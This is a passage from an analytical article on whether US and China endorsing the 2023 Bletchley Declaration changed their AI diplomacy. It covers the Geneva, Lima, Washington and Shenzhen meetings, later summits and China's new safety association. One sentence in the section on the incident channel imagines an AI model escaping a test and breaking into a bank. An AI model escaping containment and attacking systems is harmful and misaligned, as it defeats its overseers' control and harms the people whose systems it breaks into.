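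The earlier joint texts were about ethics or weapons rather than advanced general-purpose models, which is a good argument for the narrow version of the claim that Bletchley came first. It doesn't support the broader versions, because biased decisions and military escalation are AI risks too. Under the 2019 principles, any AI system should also be safe under foreseeable misuse, which would apply to a chatbot as much as to a credit-scoring program. But nothing in those principles indicates that the governments behind them thought an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

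## Whether the joint endorsement mattered

Experts disagreed about the value of the joint endorsement in the week of the summit. Some thought it could lead the United States and China to cooperate on AI, while others expected their rivalry over technology to prevent that. The two governments have dealt with each other on AI several times since, and those dealings support parts of both views.

### The debate in November 2023

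Richard Ghiasy, a senior fellow at the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, told Sim that the endorsement was "very significant". He argued that AI crosses borders and that the two biggest technology powers had put aside their differences in the global interest. He thought Xi and Biden, who were expected to meet later that month, were likely to discuss cooperation on AI regulation, which he called "low-hanging fruit".

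Jeffrey Ding, a George Washington University professor who studies China's technology, told Henshall that simply including China was important because China and the United States were the two major players in developing frontier models. He thought China was behind, with ChatGPT sometimes beating Baidu's Ernie Bot even in Chinese, but Chinese companies were investing heavily and the gap could soon close.

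Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argued that rivals can cooperate on a narrow common interest without becoming friends. He cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although "no one would say" that they had good relations. He also doubted that export controls would be enough to govern AI, and he wanted summits, the G7 and bilateral talks to continue side by side.

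Bill Drexel, the think-tank analyst who had heard tension in Wu's speech, thought such cooperation unlikely. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the declaration, the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Drexel called American policy "something close to economic war on China" and thought it was better evidence of the relationship than the summit was. He said American diplomats had tried to treat climate change, space debris and biological risks as common concerns, but felt that China "chronically subordinates" such issues to its rivalry with America. He thought China might become keener on AI safety if its leaders decided that chip controls had kept China from matching American progress, because they might then want strict international rules to slow the Americans down.

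Drexel and Trager disagree mainly about whether the two governments can handle a shared danger separately from their rivalry. If Drexel was right, talks on AI should have struggled whenever the rivalry got worse, while Trager's view implies that small agreements should have appeared even while relations stayed bad.

### Geneva, the United Nations and Lima

Ghiasy's prediction came true within two weeks. Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023 and, according to the White House's summary, affirmed the need to address the risks of "advanced AI systems" through talks between the two governments. The Chinese summary also lists a dialogue on AI. The subject described in the American summary is close to that of the Bletchley Declaration, but neither summary cites the Declaration. Bletchley may have made the agreement easier to reach, but there is no public evidence that it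 did.

The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and produced no joint statement. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch", with American technical experts on one side and Chinese political and foreign policy officials on the other. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to stabilise the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. This is roughly what Drexel had described, although both sides had brought grievances.

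The two governments agreed more easily at the United Nations. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI for development, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the United States supported. Neither resolution is about frontier AI, and the American one excludes military uses.

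The most specific result of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the affirmation in their published summaries, and Reuters described it as a first-of-its-kind step between the two countries. According to the White House's summary, the leaders were building on their dialogue on AI and their support for each other's UN resolutions. The summary does not mention Bletchley. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks began, still called the Lima statement "the only concrete bilateral AI understanding to date". Sandia National Laboratories described the results of the bilateral talks as modest.

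The rivalry continued throughout. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan, which fits Drexel's complaint well. Yet four months later Xi agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons. On 2 December, sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls again.

According to Asia Society, the Geneva channel, which held this first round of talks, did not survive the transition from Biden to Trump. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), one person who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue recalled that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it". Drexel had worried about China's willingness to protect a common interest from politics, but in this case the Americans let the talks lapse without a Chinese walkout.

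### The summits that followed Bletchley

If Bletchley had started a habit of joint US–China endorsement, it should have shown at the later AI summits, which are its direct successors. The table also includes the later texts from the separate REAIM series on military AI.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul ministerial statement on AI safety, May 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
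| REAIM blueprint on military AI, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, February 2025 | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
| REAIM text on military AI, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| New Delhi declaration on AI's impact, February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

China sent officials to the ministers' meeting in Seoul but did not endorse the ministers' statement. Nor did it join the leaders' declaration that ten countries and the EU had adopted the day before. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined a set of voluntary safety commitments in Seoul. In Paris, China endorsed the summit statement, but the United States, which had endorsed the one in Seoul, refused. Vice-President JD Vance warned the Paris summit that too much regulation could kill a growing industry.

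The two countries did not endorse the same summit text again until New Delhi, more than two years after Bletchley. More than 80 countries endorsed that text, which was mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. In the same month, both countries declined to join the text on military AI in A Coruña, which only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed.

The scientific report chaired by Yoshua Bengio is the other direct result of Bletchley. Both governments had representatives on the advisory panel for its first full edition, in January 2025. The United States then withheld its backing from the 2026 edition, while China continued to take part. So even the most concrete commitment the two governments made at Bletchley lasted only one full edition.

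### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. China's foreign ministry confirmed this on 19 May in a briefing posted on gov.cn, the Chinese government's website.

Bletchley seems to have had little to do with the Trump administration's AI talks with China. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, American officials said that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, a powerful new model from the American company Anthropic, had prompted quiet discussions before the visit. One senior official said that the White House wanted a channel for communicating about AI like those it had in other areas. The Bletchley Declaration had warned of frontier models' risks to cybersecurity, but the administration entered talks only two and a half years later, in response to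 an actual model.

The talks began in September, and several sources called them a first. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described them as the first official bilateral talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* called them the first US–China dialogue on AI under his administration. In Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called them the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Each claim needs its qualifier because of the earlier talks in Geneva. The ministry's wording also shows that the AI talks took place during a round of trade negotiations (the eighth), so they were less separate from the rivalry than Chen's description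 suggested.

Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Reuters beforehand that the two sides would probably try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. If he was right that they still needed a definition, the one they had endorsed at Bletchley had been of little use to them.

The G20 also produced the Carolina Principles that September, under the US presidency. Because the G20 works by consensus, the United States and China presumably both accepted them, as they had accepted its AI principles in 2019. The Carolina Principles are at least as likely to draw on that earlier work as on Bletchley.

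### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and afterwards each government published its own account. The accounts agree in substance that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting in November, and would have a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents.

The two governments do not agree on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had decided to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) does not use the term and reports a dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)". Trump had written that Xi "seemed to like" the new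 name, and a polite remark by Xi over dinner could explain the difference. The difference is small, but it is a reason to be careful with any agreement that only one of the two governments has described.

The Chinese side put more weight on misuse. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said the leaders had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry also announced a planned memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. It found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole.

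Nobody has explained publicly how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. In November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements left out who would staff it and what would follow an alert. If an American company's model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, the company would have strong reasons to keep quiet, and nothing made public so far would oblige Washington to pass on a warning, even though the channel seems intended for such cases.

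This is narrow cooperation between rivals, as Trager had predicted, but much less than his example, the non-proliferation treaty, which is binding, has inspectors, and limits what other countries may do. A closer precedent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and Berkowitz reports that some people have compared the new channel to a Cold War "red telephone". A Chinese commentator quoted in China Daily made a similar comparison, saying that the superpowers had cooperated on reducing nuclear risk while competing fiercely. A hotline can prevent a misunderstanding, but it does not limit what either side builds. Neither leader wanted such limits. *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reported that both had rebuffed calls from within the American technology industry to slow AI development.

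### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year. Nine days earlier, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, had said the meeting would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would have been notable because China was not part of the testing plan that Britain and its partners agreed at Bletchley.

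The dialogue probably did not meet in November as planned. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, and no report of a separate session seems to have appeared by early December. The leaders did discuss AI themselves, and officials could have met without announcing it.

What the leaders agreed on military AI is also uncertain, because the claim comes from one side. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Only the first wording would clearly cover a single drone choosing a target.

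The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's statement rather than an agreement, although the same report says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. It does not mention military AI. The two accounts are compatible, and Bessent may have described a part of the conversation that Beijing left out. But for the 2024 Lima meeting, both governments published the same commitment on nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement would be broader than that one, and the evidence for it is weaker.

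BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a wider deal on AI safety. That report needs better support, because the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither Bessent's reported remarks nor Xinhua's account, and Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side has explained how even the military agreement would work. Bessent called it one of the major achievements of the trip but does not seem to have called it a first.

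Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had again tightened its chip controls, this time also targeting data centres outside China where Chinese customers rent computing power. The timing closely resembles that of October 2023, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports analysts' concern that the new curbs would test the truce between the two countries. Drexel was right that chip controls would remain central to the relationship. The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking about AI, but they may be one reason the talks have produced so little.

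### Bletchley's influence within China

The best evidence that Bletchley changed something comes from inside China. In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest traced its origins through dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and party documents. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), they write that including prominent Chinese figures in international forums such as Bletchley "legitimized AI safety as a potential policy priority". Well-connected Chinese experts began building their own institute after the summit, and after Britain and the United States had founded theirs.

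This is a causal claim backed by research, and no one offers one for the talks in Geneva or Washington. It is still limited. Singer and colleagues date Chinese scientists' concern about AI safety to the late 2010s, and they give some of the credit to a separate public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Andrew Yao, a prominent computer scientist and one of CnAISDA's leading figures, co-wrote a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI a few days before the summit opened. Drexel suspected at the time that Chinese officials had approved it in advance, perhaps because they shared the concern or to buy time for China's own AI development.

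CnAISDA also does less than its counterparts. When Singer and colleagues wrote, it mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. It showed few signs of testing models itself, although some of its member institutions did. Its exact relationship with the state was unclear. Singer and colleagues think the government supported it mostly to gain a place in international discussions, while economic growth remained the priority at home. But they saw signs in a speech by Xi that CnAISDA might be influencing China's leaders.

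Their account supports Ding more than Ghiasy. It credits the inclusion of Chinese experts and the example of foreign safety institutes, and gives no special role to Washington and Beijing endorsing the same text. If China had attended Bletchley without endorsing anything, its experts might well have built the same institute.
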